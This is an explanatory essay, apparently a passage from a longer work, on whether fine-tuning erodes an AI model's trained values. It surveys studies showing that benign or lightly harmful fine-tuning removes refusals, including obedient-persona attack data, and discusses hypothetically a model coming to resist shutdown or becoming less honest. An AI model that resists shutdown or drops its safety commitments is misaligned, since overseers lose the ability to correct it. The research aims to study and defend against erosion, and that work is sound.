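# Whether continued fine-tuning erodes values an AI model rarely uses

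## What a rarely exercised value is and why training might erode it

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model on a smaller, chosen body of data. Companies use it to make a general language model better at programming or at acting as an agent for their customers. It can also weaken safety behaviour that the developer trained into the model earlier. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found this even after benign fine-tuning, where the data contain no harmful requests or answers. Erosion is the neutral word for the weakening of a trained behaviour during later training that had some other purpose.

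Most of the evidence on erosion concerns a single behaviour, the refusal of harmful requests, but the larger worry is about values in general. A value commitment is a stable disposition to act, or refuse to act, for the sake of something a model's training taught it to care about. Some commitments may matter enormously in rare situations yet be exercised by hardly any training examples. If training erodes whatever it does not exercise, these commitments would be among the first to disappear, and a model trained for long enough would keep only simple goals that are regularly rewarded. The refusal experiments alone do not support so broad a claim, and several steps in the argument for it could be wrong.

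A running example helps to distinguish those points. A developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe, and to stop without resisting when an operator announces in the middle of a job that the system is going offline. The developer tests both behaviours and finds that they work. The model is then trained on many thousands of coding tasks, in which it repairs broken programs and earns a reward for each repair that passes its tests. Nobody asks for a nerve agent recipe or shuts the model down during these tasks. The question is whether the model will still refuse the request and accept shutdown if either situation arises afterwards.

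The example is only slightly idealised. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes an imagined coding assistant that keeps learning from its users and after six months no longer has the weights its evaluators examined.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are mostly these weights. The same parameters hold both the model's values and its skills. Whatever makes it refuse a request for help with a nerve agent is spread over the numbers that also make it good at Portuguese or at fixing a loop in code.

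*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of training. In pretraining, the network sees billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A text model learns one skill from this, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The result is a base model, which is not yet an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on the later stages, says the base model simply continues the pattern in front of it.

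All training after that is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers to instructions. Preference tuning uses people's choices between pairs of answers, or a second network that predicts those choices. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. In the running example, the model learned refusal and shutdown acceptance in the supervised and preference stages, and the coding run is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

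*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, an essay on what drives models during reinforcement learning, raises the worry that the character a model acquires during instruction tuning may drift, because the reinforcement learning that follows can use as much computing power as pretraining, or more, on very different data. Training also continues after release. Bengio and colleagues note that developers often fine-tune a model again to keep it current, since repeating pretraining would cost far too much.

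### What a single training step does

Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the model's output is bad. For supervised fine-tuning, take $m$ examples, each with standing instructions $s_i$, a user's message $u_i$ and a desired answer $a_i$. In the notation of Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning looks for the change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights $\theta$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid [s_i, u_i]; \theta + \Delta\theta).$$

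For each weight, the gradient of this loss gives the direction in which a small change would lower the loss and how steeply the loss would fall. A gradient update moves all the weights one small step in these directions. The learning rate, $\eta$, sets the size of the step.

The sum covers only the $m$ examples. If all of them are coding tasks, a change that ruins the model's refusals neither raises nor lowers the sum, as long as the code still comes out right. Whether the refusals change therefore depends on which weights the coding updates happen to alter.

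In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes several answers of its own, a checker scores them, and the update makes the better ones more probable and the worse ones less so. This is called on-policy training because the model learns from outputs it has just produced. The objective still averages over the prompts in the training set, so the same gap remains.

Two additions to the basic update bear on erosion. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. In AdamW, the variant that Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced, one update reads

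$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda\theta_t,$$

where $\hat m_t$ is a running average of recent gradients, $\hat v_t$ a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The last term is the decay. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical value of $\lambda$ for language models, and stresses that the decay acts on all parameters alike, whatever their gradient history. So a weight that only refusals need, and that coding tasks leave alone, gets no gradient and still shrinks.

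When a weight receives no gradient, weight decay multiplies it by $(1-\eta\lambda)$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient. This gives a timescale of about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. *Straight to Zero* (2025), a study of learning-rate schedules, uses the same quantity as a rough measure of how far back a model's weights average over past updates, and *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) describes weight decay as the control on how quickly parameters forget. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.00001, which is plausible for fine-tuning, the timescale is a million steps, and 10,000 steps of pure decay shrink the weight by about 1%. At a learning rate of 0.0003, which is more typical of pretraining, the same 10,000 steps shrink it by about 26%. Decay alone is therefore a poor explanation for anything that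 happens within a short fine-tuning run.

The other addition is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a prompt $x$, an original model $\pi_0$ and a tuned model $\pi$, it is

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}.$$

Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and the original model refuses 99 times in 100. A tuned model that refuses 98 times in 100 has a divergence of about 0.004 from the original, and one that refuses half the time has a divergence of about 1.6. Many reinforcement learning recipes maximise the reward minus some multiple of this divergence, which keeps the tuned model from moving too far from the original.

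Trainers compute that penalty on the prompts they train on, so in the coding run it measures drift on coding prompts and would not directly register a collapse in refusals. It may still protect the model's values indirectly. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that divergence measured only on the new task predicts how much performance a model loses on old, unrelated tasks. They also found that on-policy reinforcement learning causes less divergence and forgetting than supervised fine-tuning that reaches the same new skill. Their old tasks mostly tested abilities such as general knowledge and programming, so the result bears on values only by analogy.

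### Catastrophic forgetting before language models

Neural networks can sharply lose an earlier ability when they train on something new, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of work on the problem, describes the 1989 experiment that brought it to light. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, until it got all of them right. They then taught it the 17 sums that involve a two, without showing it the ones again. Within one to five rounds of the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round it was zero. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one also forget, but gradually.

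French attributes the problem to networks' use of a single set of shared weights. Sharing lets a network generalise from one case to another, but it also means that an update for one case disturbs others, to a degree that depends on how much they overlap. On French's account, the hardest case is new material whose inputs closely resemble the old ones but whose correct outputs are quite different. Refusals fit this description, since "write a script that copies these files to a server" and "write a script that steals these files" look much alike but call for opposite responses.

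Networks that had first trained on a broad sample of the same kind of material forgot far less, and in some experiments the interference almost disappeared. Modern language models have had extremely broad training of this kind, so the addition result can't be assumed to apply to them. Rehearsal, which means mixing examples of the old behaviour into the new training, also reduced forgetting in every form that researchers tried.

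Rehearsal requires keeping the old data. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, a paper from the AI company DeepMind, offered a way to do without it, elastic weight consolidation. After the network has learned task A, the method records the value $a_i$ of each weight and estimates how much that weight matters to task A, a quantity $F_i$ that comes from the Fisher information (roughly, how sharply the network's output responds to that weight). While the network learns task B, it minimises

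$$L_B(w) + \frac{c}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - a_i)^2.$$

Here $L_B$ is the ordinary loss on task B, $w_i$ is the current value of each weight, and the constant $c$ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The extra term works like a set of springs, stiff on the weights that task A needs and slack on the rest. The first test used a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the image pixels scrambled in a different order. Plain training forgot the earlier tasks. Springs of equal stiffness on every weight limited the forgetting but left too little freedom to learn the new task. Varying the stiffness by weight let the network learn the new task while retaining the earlier ones. On sets of ten Atari games in sequence, an agent with ordinary training never learned to play more than one game at a time, while an agent with the springs learned several. A replication with the same title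 by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed the benefit on digit tasks, though the network learned new tasks slightly less efficiently.

The method can work because large networks have spare capacity, so many different settings of the weights solve task B, and some of them lie close to the solution for task A. Whether the network forgets task A depends on which solution training reaches. But the method computes $F_i$ from task A, so someone has to specify what task A is. A developer can protect refusals this way because they have thousands of examples of them. It is harder to protect a commitment for which no one has written any examples.

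### What counts as rarely exercised

A training example exercises a value if a model without that value would do worse on the example. A value is rarely exercised when few or none of the examples in the current training data do this, however often the model relies on the value in deployment. A deployed model might refuse a hundred dangerous requests a day, but if none of those conversations enters its training data, no gradient update will reflect them.

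By this test, the coding run does not exercise shutdown acceptance at all. Honesty is less clear, since a checker that catches faked test results does exercise it a little. Training can also work against a value it never exercises, rather than just leaving it alone. Every coding task rewards compliance, and long tasks reward working until the job is done, so the run could push against shutdown acceptance even if no shutdown occurs in it. Qi and colleagues suggested both kinds of cause for the erosion they saw: forgetting of the earlier safety training, and a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless. These causes are hard to tell apart in an experiment whose data consist entirely of compliant answers, and only forgetting would support the idea that disuse causes the erosion.

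*Shard Theory*, an overview of a research programme on how reinforcement shapes an agent's values, offers a more theoretical account. It describes a value as a computation in the network that switches on in certain contexts and steers behaviour there. Reward reinforces whichever computations were active when it arrived, which would explain why an often-rewarded coding habit grows stronger and spreads to new contexts. The theory is much less clear about what happens to a computation that never switches on and so receives neither reward nor penalty. That computation might remain unchanged, or a stronger one might start to steer behaviour in its place. According to the overview, the theory is more likely than not to fail, so it is best treated as a source of hypotheses.

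### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case for worrying about rarely exercised values runs as follows.

1. *Later training changes behaviour that it does not exercise.* Without this there is no problem. The addition network shows that it can happen, and the fine-tuning results on refusals suggest that it happens in chat models. How much, and under which kinds of training, is a matter for measurement.

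2. *Rarely exercised values are lost sooner than other abilities.* On a weak reading the comparison is with abilities that the new training uses, and then the premise is nearly trivial. The interesting comparison is with abilities that lie equally idle. The coding model does not speak Portuguese during its run either. If its Portuguese fades as fast as its refusals, the cause is ordinary forgetting and values have no special weakness. One reason to expect a difference is that pretraining contains oceans of Portuguese, whereas safety training is a thin layer that came late.

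3. *The loss is removal, not suppression.* Suppression means that the underlying disposition remains in the network but no longer controls the output. Removal means that it has gone.

4. *What remains is simpler and more often rewarded.* This does not follow from the other premises. Erosion might just as well leave a muddle. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on models that keep learning in use, gives a reason to expect a direction: such a model undergoes what amounts to a new phase of training, with success at its assigned job as the objective, and will tend to become the kind of agent that scores well on it. The essay's comparison is with people paid by the billable hour, who can become less honest about how they spend their time. Some writers go further and expect the decency that a model absorbs in pretraining to become diluted as such learning accumulates.

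5. *Ordinary training practice does not repair the loss.* Developers choose their data, and can keep alignment examples in the mix or finish with a round of safety training. The continual-learning essay grants this for training inside the company, and suggests that a short daily session of character training might do something similar for models that learn on the job. The premise is most plausible where nobody curates the data.

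The full conclusion, that the model is left with nothing but simple goals, depends on all five premises. Many practical problems could arise if only two of them are true. If training disturbs behaviour that it does not exercise, and nothing in the usual routine restores that behaviour, then the coding model may resist shutdown, whether its old disposition is gone or only outweighed by others.

### Four possible outcomes

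After the coding run, one of several things may have happened to the model's refusals and its acceptance of shutdown. In interference, updates for the coding tasks changed parameters that the old behaviour also depends on. In pruning, the mechanism behind the behaviour disappeared because nothing used it. In suppression, the mechanism is still there, but something else now determines the output. In persistence, which discussions of this subject tend to skip, the behaviour remains intact. Each case should produce different measurements.

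| Outcome | Speed | Selectivity | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | Early, often within the first updates, and greater with larger updates | Strikes whatever shares parameters with the new task, worst where similar inputs need different answers | Anything from quick to slow, depending on how much the updates overwrote |
| Pruning | Slow, growing with the length of training and the strength of weight decay | Strikes what is unused and spares parts that other tasks also need | Slow, about as long as learning the behaviour for the first time |
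| Suppression | Can be early | Patchy: the behaviour may fail with one style of prompt and return with another | Quick, from a few examples or a change of prompt |
| Persistence | No decline, however long the training | None | Nothing to recover |

The rows can overlap because interference is a process that can leave a behaviour suppressed. For example, a coding update might leave the model's recognition of dangerous requests untouched but weaken its link to refusal. The speed of the loss helps most in distinguishing interference from pruning. If refusals drop within a few hundred updates at a low learning rate, the decay arithmetic above rules out weight decay as the main cause. The order in which behaviours fade also helps distinguish the two. Under pruning, two equally idle behaviours should fade together if they depend equally on parts that nothing else uses, whereas under interference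 the one closer to the coding data should fade first.

Recovery is the oldest of these tests. Early researchers judged a network to have forgotten if it gave wrong answers, until Hetherington and Seidenberg borrowed a measure from nineteenth-century memory research called savings, the time it takes to relearn the lost material. French's review reports that networks which seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn the material very quickly, though later work found cases where the loss went deeper. The review also describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. They returned to 40 no faster than they had made the earlier switch, as if the old timing had vanished. Rats that had learned both intervals side by side could later switch between them rapidly. How a behaviour was first learned therefore seems to affect whether any trace of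 it remains.

The savings test is harder to interpret in language models. Pretraining teaches them a great deal about what is dangerous and how people decline requests, so a model may learn to refuse from a handful of examples even if it never refused before. Quick recovery is evidence of suppression only if it is quicker than first-time learning in a comparable model without the safety training. French's *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, a short workshop report from 1993, already describes relevant prior knowledge as changing how a network stores new items.

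It is plausible to start by assuming that rarely used values persist, because large networks have so much spare capacity. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) offers some support. The study put 550 questions on contested topics to Llama and Qwen models at many points during post-training, and used another model to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning set the pattern quickly. In one small Llama model, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 within about the first tenth of the training steps. Standard preference tuning afterwards changed much less, though one method raised support for action on climate change by 0.27. *Value Drifts* attributes the generally small changes to common datasets in which the preferred and rejected answers take nearly the same stances, so training puts little pressure on the model's own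 stances. Preference tuning is also modest compared with a long reinforcement learning run.

### Refusal as a stand-in for values

That study is unusual in measuring something other than refusals. *Helpfulness Hurts* (Brazilek and Seawell, 2026) is another exception. It tests whether a Llama model keeps its compassion for animals through later training, and whether the subject of the later data makes a difference. Most researchers count refusals because lists of harmful requests are easy to find, an answer either helps with the request or does not, and a second model can grade thousands of answers cheaply.

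But refusal is an unusual behaviour. Developers train it heavily, which might make it sturdier than a commitment that rests on a few dozen examples, and in that case the refusal experiments understate the danger to other values. Refusal also conflicts with what nearly all fine-tuning data reward, which is doing as the user asks. That might make it more fragile than values which coding or customer service never contradicts, so the experiments could instead overstate the danger. Nobody knows how large either effect is. Refusal counts also don't show whether a model holds the commitment behind the behaviour. A model can decline a nerve agent request because it has some working concern for the people who would die, or because requests that mention nerve agents lead to a stock apology. Both count as refusals, so a drop in the count could mean the loss of either.

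Acceptance of shutdown is closer to the sort of commitment the argument is about, since it matters in rare moments and coding data never exercise it. It is also harder to test. A tester has to stage a convincing shutdown in the middle of a task, and a model that stops politely may have recognised that the shutdown was staged.

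## How much safety behaviour harmless fine-tuning removes

Premise 1 is that later training changes behaviour it does not exercise. Nearly all the relevant measurements are counts of refusals before and after fine-tuning, and Qi and colleagues published the first large set in 2023. They tested Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights anyone can download, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service. They gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5.

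| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful requests with harmful answers | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 10 conversations in which the model plays an always-obedient agent | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (everyday requests with helpful answers) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (the same kind of material) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
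| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions. The harmful examples and the obedient persona are attacks, so the losses they cause are not erosion. But these attacks show how little training it takes to undo refusals. On Llama, the ten harmful examples amounted to five gradient updates. The benign datasets did less damage, but after a single pass over any of them, a model that had almost never given a fully harmful answer did so for about one request in eight or more.

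### Which harmless examples do the damage

An average over a whole dataset hides large differences between examples. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the worst ones with a simple piece of calculus. Suppose one gradient update on a harmless example $z$ moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta - \eta\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta)$, where $\ell$ is the loss and $\eta$ the learning rate. The loss on any other example $z'$ then falls by approximately

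$$\ell(z';\theta)-\ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta\,\langle \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta),\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z';\theta)\rangle.$$

Let $z$ be a harmless training example and $z'$ a harmful request with a harmful answer. If their gradients point in similar directions, the dot product of the gradients is positive and training on $z$ makes the harmful answer more likely. He et al. ranked the examples in Alpaca by how closely their gradients matched those of ten harmful answers and how little they matched those of safe answers to the same ten requests.

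They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on separate sets of 100 examples and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The rate was 66.5% after training on the 100 highest-ranked examples, 13.0% after 100 random ones, and 3.8% after the 100 lowest-ranked. When they selected 100 examples with a second method, which compared the model's internal representations of the examples, the rate was 71.0%, higher than the 65.8% for 100 openly harmful examples.

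Many of the damaging examples were lists or arithmetic problems. Format alone accounted for much of the effect. When the researchers rewrote the answers to 100 random requests as lists, the rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. They conjecture that the opening words matter most, since a model that has learned to begin with "1." is less likely to begin with "I'm sorry".

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the ranking to whole datasets and newer models. They score each example by whether its update moves the weights more towards a copy of the model trained on harmful answers than towards a copy with extra safety training. For Qwen3-8B, they trained a separate model on each of five sets of 1,000 Dolly examples. From the highest-scoring set to the lowest, the attack success rates were 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct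 on Alpaca, the rates were 65.8% for the highest-scoring set and 0.4% for the lowest.

Disuse does not easily explain these spreads. He et al. had filtered both harmful material and refusals out of their data, so the model got no practice at refusing whether it trained on the top hundred examples or the bottom hundred. Disuse alone should have done about the same damage in both cases. The two sets of examples pushed the weights in different directions.

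Safety can also decline late in training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and graded its answers with a separate safety model throughout. At first the weights moved quickly towards those of a harmful copy of the model, but the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4, so a developer testing the model then would have found little wrong. The weights later moved more slowly, yet the score dropped below 1. Llama-3.1 declined more evenly when trained on Alpaca. Larger datasets did more harm, with Qwen's final score falling from 3.8 after training on 3,000 Alpaca examples to −0.3 after 50,000.

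### Maths, film reviews and code

Alpaca and Dolly resemble ordinary chat, but companies often fine-tune on something narrower. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) tested three such tasks. GSM8K is a set of school maths word problems, SST2 asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, and the third is a set of Python programming tasks with explanations. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B without any remedy led to an attack success rate of 66.0% after the maths, 46.4% after the code and 6.2% after the film reviews. After the maths, the rate was 83.7% for Mistral-7B and 78.8% for Gemma-2B.

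The maths and film-review runs used identical settings and 5,000 examples each, and neither dataset calls for refusals. Yet the model answered two thirds of harmful requests after the maths run and about one in sixteen after the film-review run. Here too, the content of the new training mattered far more than its lack of refusals. One possible reason is that a step-by-step maths solution looks more like an answer to a harmful request than a film-review answer does, since the latter is a single label.

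These experiments also tell against weight decay as the cause. Alssum and colleagues trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method that freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, beside it. The model then computes with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $r$ is the width of the thin matrices and $\alpha$ a scaling constant. Weight decay in such a run shrinks only $A$ and $B$, which pulls the model back towards its original state. The weights that produced the old refusals do not shrink at all, and the refusals collapse anyway. Something in the added matrices must be overriding or disrupting them.

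There is reason to be careful with the size of these losses, because Alssum and colleagues safety-trained base models themselves instead of starting from a finished chat model. They used 10,000 supervised examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Meta trained its Llama-2 chat model much more thoroughly, with several rounds of reinforcement learning on safety data.

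### Idle refusals or training in compliance?

Much of this damage may come from the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, since almost every example in Alpaca rewards doing what the user asks. If so, the results are weak evidence about values that later training neither reinforces nor opposes.

*Do as I do (Safely)* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether rewording harmless training data, while keeping its subject the same, affects safety. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on seven task datasets, including maths problems, multiple-choice questions and sentence completions. In their usual format, all seven left the attack success rate at 0% on a standard list of harmful instructions. The researchers then had another model rewrite the tasks as commands with fully worded answers, added an obedient persona, or did both. For six of the seven datasets, the worst of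 these versions raised the rate by at least 25 percentage points. The cleanest comparison is on GPT-3.5, where training on questions about everyday physical common sense gave a rate of 0.19% with the usual wording and 29.4% when the same questions were reworded as commands.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) made the comparison on a much larger scale, using 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. It counted refusal as weakened when a model answered at least 10 percentage points more of the harmful requests than before. Seven of the models were trained with LoRA three times on every dataset. Among these, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and the programming set Code-Alpaca in 15. The median rises in the share of harmful requests answered were 22, 22 and 15 points.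 The maths set GSM8K and a set of medical exam questions mostly changed that share by only a few points. When asked for instructions on robbing a bank, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still refused after the GSM8K run but gave a numbered plan after the Alpaca run.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) make a more specific version of the objection in *Safety Offset Learning*. They argue that the damage comes from harmless requests the model would at first refuse, because training it to answer them teaches it to suppress refusal, which can carry over to requests it should refuse. They reworded harmless Alpaca requests so that the model refused about a third of them, and kept the original harmless answers. Training on 1,000 of these raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average harmfulness score from 1.01 to 2.82 on the 1-to-5 scale, while ordinary Alpaca examples raised it only to 1.13.

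The effect was larger when the model had initially refused more of the training requests. Four sets of 100 examples shared the same topics and answers but had initial refusal rates of 6%, 18%, 49% and 88%. After training, the scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. The effect transferred to harmful requests only if no superficial cue set the training requests apart, because otherwise the model could learn to ignore that cue without becoming less likely to refuse other requests.

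One control for this account failed. Wang, Hu and colleagues kept the reworded requests but trained the model to refuse them, expecting its safety to survive. It did, but only because the model now refused harmless requests too. It refused all of them in one version and two thirds in another, where the training refusals were more varied. The researchers consider the question unresolved. The account also fits poorly with the earlier rankings. When they tested the 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues' method selects, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused only 2% of them before training, yet training on them still raised its score to 1.59. Data can evidently weaken refusal even when the model openly refuses almost none of the requests in it.

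Maths problems are the best available test of the whole objection, because training on them pushes a model less towards obeying commands and several groups have used the same dataset. Those groups got sharply different results.

| Study | Model before training | GSM8K training | Harmful requests answered afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiras and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | one pass | 0% |
| He and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 random examples, five passes | 41% |
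| Alssum and colleagues | Llama-2-7B with 10,000 alignment examples | 5,000 examples, three passes | 66% |
| Wang, Hu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1,000 examples | 3% |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,600 examples | at most 1.4% |
| Cao and colleagues | OLMo-2-13B-Instruct | 1,600 examples | 23 to 35 points more than before |

The groups graded answers differently, but not by enough to explain the gap between 0% and 41%. Chance plays some part, since the five runs behind He and colleagues' figure had a standard deviation of 17.5 points, and Cao and colleagues found gaps of up to 26 points between runs that differed only in their random seed. Limited safety training probably explains much of the 66%. Nobody has explained why OLMo, a finished chat model, lost much of its refusal behaviour after training on school arithmetic in all three runs. So the objection explains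 most of the damage from instruction data, but not some cases in which training that had little to do with obedience still weakened refusal badly.

### Gentler training

Cao and colleagues and Wang, Hu and colleagues both trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca. After Cao and colleagues trained the model on instruction data, it answered between 34% and 59% of harmful requests. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that ordinary Alpaca had almost no effect on its safety behaviour, but they used a cleaned version of the data and half the learning rate, and trained fewer of the weights. Harsh training settings may therefore cause much of the reported damage.

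Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that training settings affect how much safety behaviour is lost. They varied the learning rate, the batch size (how many examples each update averages over) and the number of batches whose gradients the trainer adds up before it changes the weights. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best settings cut the attack success rate from 15.96% to 4.62% after fine-tuning on Dolly and from 18.46% to 8.08% after Alpaca. Keeping a running average of the weights, which holds the model nearer to its starting point, brought both rates to about 3%. Another instruction dataset, Orca, caused almost no loss even with standard settings, with attack success rates of 0% after 15,000 examples and 0.19% after 50,000. Because Orca also consists of instructions with answers, this result is some evidence against the objection that such data erodes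 safety by teaching compliance.

Kim and colleagues concede that safety training may still suffer catastrophic forgetting, but say it is far milder than earlier work suggested. Their results for other models support this. After fine-tuning on Dolly, tuning the settings greatly reduced the share of harmful requests the models answered, but Qwen2.5-3B still answered 13.3% (down from 63.5%) and Phi-3 still answered 18.3% (down from 49.0%). The tuned Llama's score on harmless but complicated prompts also fell from 80.5 to 74.8, so some of its apparent safety may be a general reluctance to answer.

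The original experiments used reasonable settings. Qi and colleagues ran their benign tests on Llama-2 with Meta's official recipe, so a customer who followed the documentation in 2023 would have seen the same loss of safety behaviour. Smaller batches and a higher learning rate made the loss worse. But settings can't be the whole explanation, because Cao and colleagues trained on Alpaca and on maths in exactly the same way and got very different results.

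Kim and colleagues' most interesting result for premise 1 came from adding random noise to Llama-2's weights, without any training data. At a certain noise level, the model's safe behaviour had disappeared, while its score for following ordinary instructions was falling only slowly. Random noise doesn't train the model to comply, so this suggests that weight changes can break refusals without targeting them. The result also fits the finding that learning rate and batch size matter, because larger and noisier updates move the weights further. Both findings point to interference, and neither suggests that disuse plays a special role.

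### What follows for premise 1 and for other values

Premise 1 is true for refusals under supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on data with no harmful requests has weakened refusals in many models from several companies, and Cao and colleagues saw this in models of up to 32 billion parameters. There is much less evidence for the narrower claim that a behaviour fades simply because training doesn't involve it. Finished chat models usually keep their refusals when fine-tuned on maths or multiple-choice questions, and the exceptions look more like side effects of the new training than fading from disuse.

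It is therefore risky to predict how other values will fare from the refusal numbers. How much a value weakens seems to depend on how thoroughly the developer trained it and how strongly the new data push against it, and both vary between values. Concern for animals has little to do with repairing programs, so fine-tuning on code might barely affect it if it is well trained. Acceptance of shutdown is more vulnerable, because coding tasks push against it and it may rest on far fewer training examples than a commercial chat model's refusals do. The thinly aligned models of Alssum and colleagues may be a better guide to how it would fare, although no experiment here varied the depth of safety training while holding everything else fixed.

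Slight evidence suggests that harmless fine-tuning may first weaken the commitments a model was trained on least. Qi and colleagues found that, in both models and with every benign dataset, the fine-tuned models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests. They suggest that the original safety data may have covered these subjects less well, or that the cause may lie in pretraining instead. If gaps in the safety data are the cause, a model's other values could weaken unevenly in the same way.

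All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. The coding run in the running example uses reinforcement learning, which Shenfeld and colleagues found to cause less forgetting, so a rate such as the 46.4% that followed supervised training on code can't be applied to it.

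## Why training on other tasks changes behaviour it never uses

The usual explanation for why harmless fine-tuning damages refusals is that it changes weights the refusals also depend on. Disuse explains little of the damage. A network with two weights is enough to show how this interference works.

### Interference between two inputs

Let the network's output be the dot product of its weights and its input, $w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Safety training has left the weights at $(1, 0)$. A dangerous request is the input $s = (1, 0)$, which gives an output of 1, meaning "refuse". The new training consists of one example, the input $x = (0.6, 0.8)$, with a desired output of 0. The network currently outputs 0.6 for this example.

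With the loss $\tfrac12(w\cdot x - y)^2$, where $y$ is the desired output, the gradient is the error times the input, or $0.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48)$. One step at a learning rate of 1 subtracts this from the weights:

$$(1, 0) - (0.36, 0.48) = (0.64, -0.48).$$

The new example now gives exactly 0. But the output for the dangerous request has dropped to 0.64, although training never showed the network that request. In general, one step changes the safety output by

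$$\Delta(w\cdot s) = -\eta\,(w\cdot x - y)\,(x\cdot s),$$

which is the learning rate times the error on the new example times the overlap between the two inputs. If the inputs are orthogonal, the overlap is zero and even a large error does no harm. With $x = (0, 1)$ and a desired output of 0.5, for instance, the weights move to $(1, 0.5)$ and the safety output stays at 1.

The formula has no term for how long the safety behaviour has been idle. After the single step the error is zero, so a million more steps on the same example would leave the safety output at 0.64. The amount of earlier safety training doesn't matter either, as long as it left the weights at $(1, 0)$.

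The network could also represent both behaviours. Weights of $(1, -0.75)$ give 1 for the dangerous request and 0 for the new example. Gradient descent did not reach these weights because it converged to the nearest point with zero error, which was 0.6 from the starting weights. The weights that keep both behaviours were 0.75 away, and the loss did not favour them over the nearer point.

For small training steps, the same formula holds in a language model, with the gradients of the two outputs replacing the two inputs. When He and colleagues ranked harmless examples by how much damage training on them would do, they relied on this kind of overlap.

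However, overlap by chance should be tiny. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, calculate that a random update to $n$ weights has about $d/n$ of its squared length in any fixed $d$-dimensional part of the space. If refusals depended on ten directions in a model with seven billion weights, that share would be one part in 700 million. Real fine-tuning does far more damage than such a small overlap could explain, so something must be lining up its updates with the directions that matter for safety.

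### Gradient conflict

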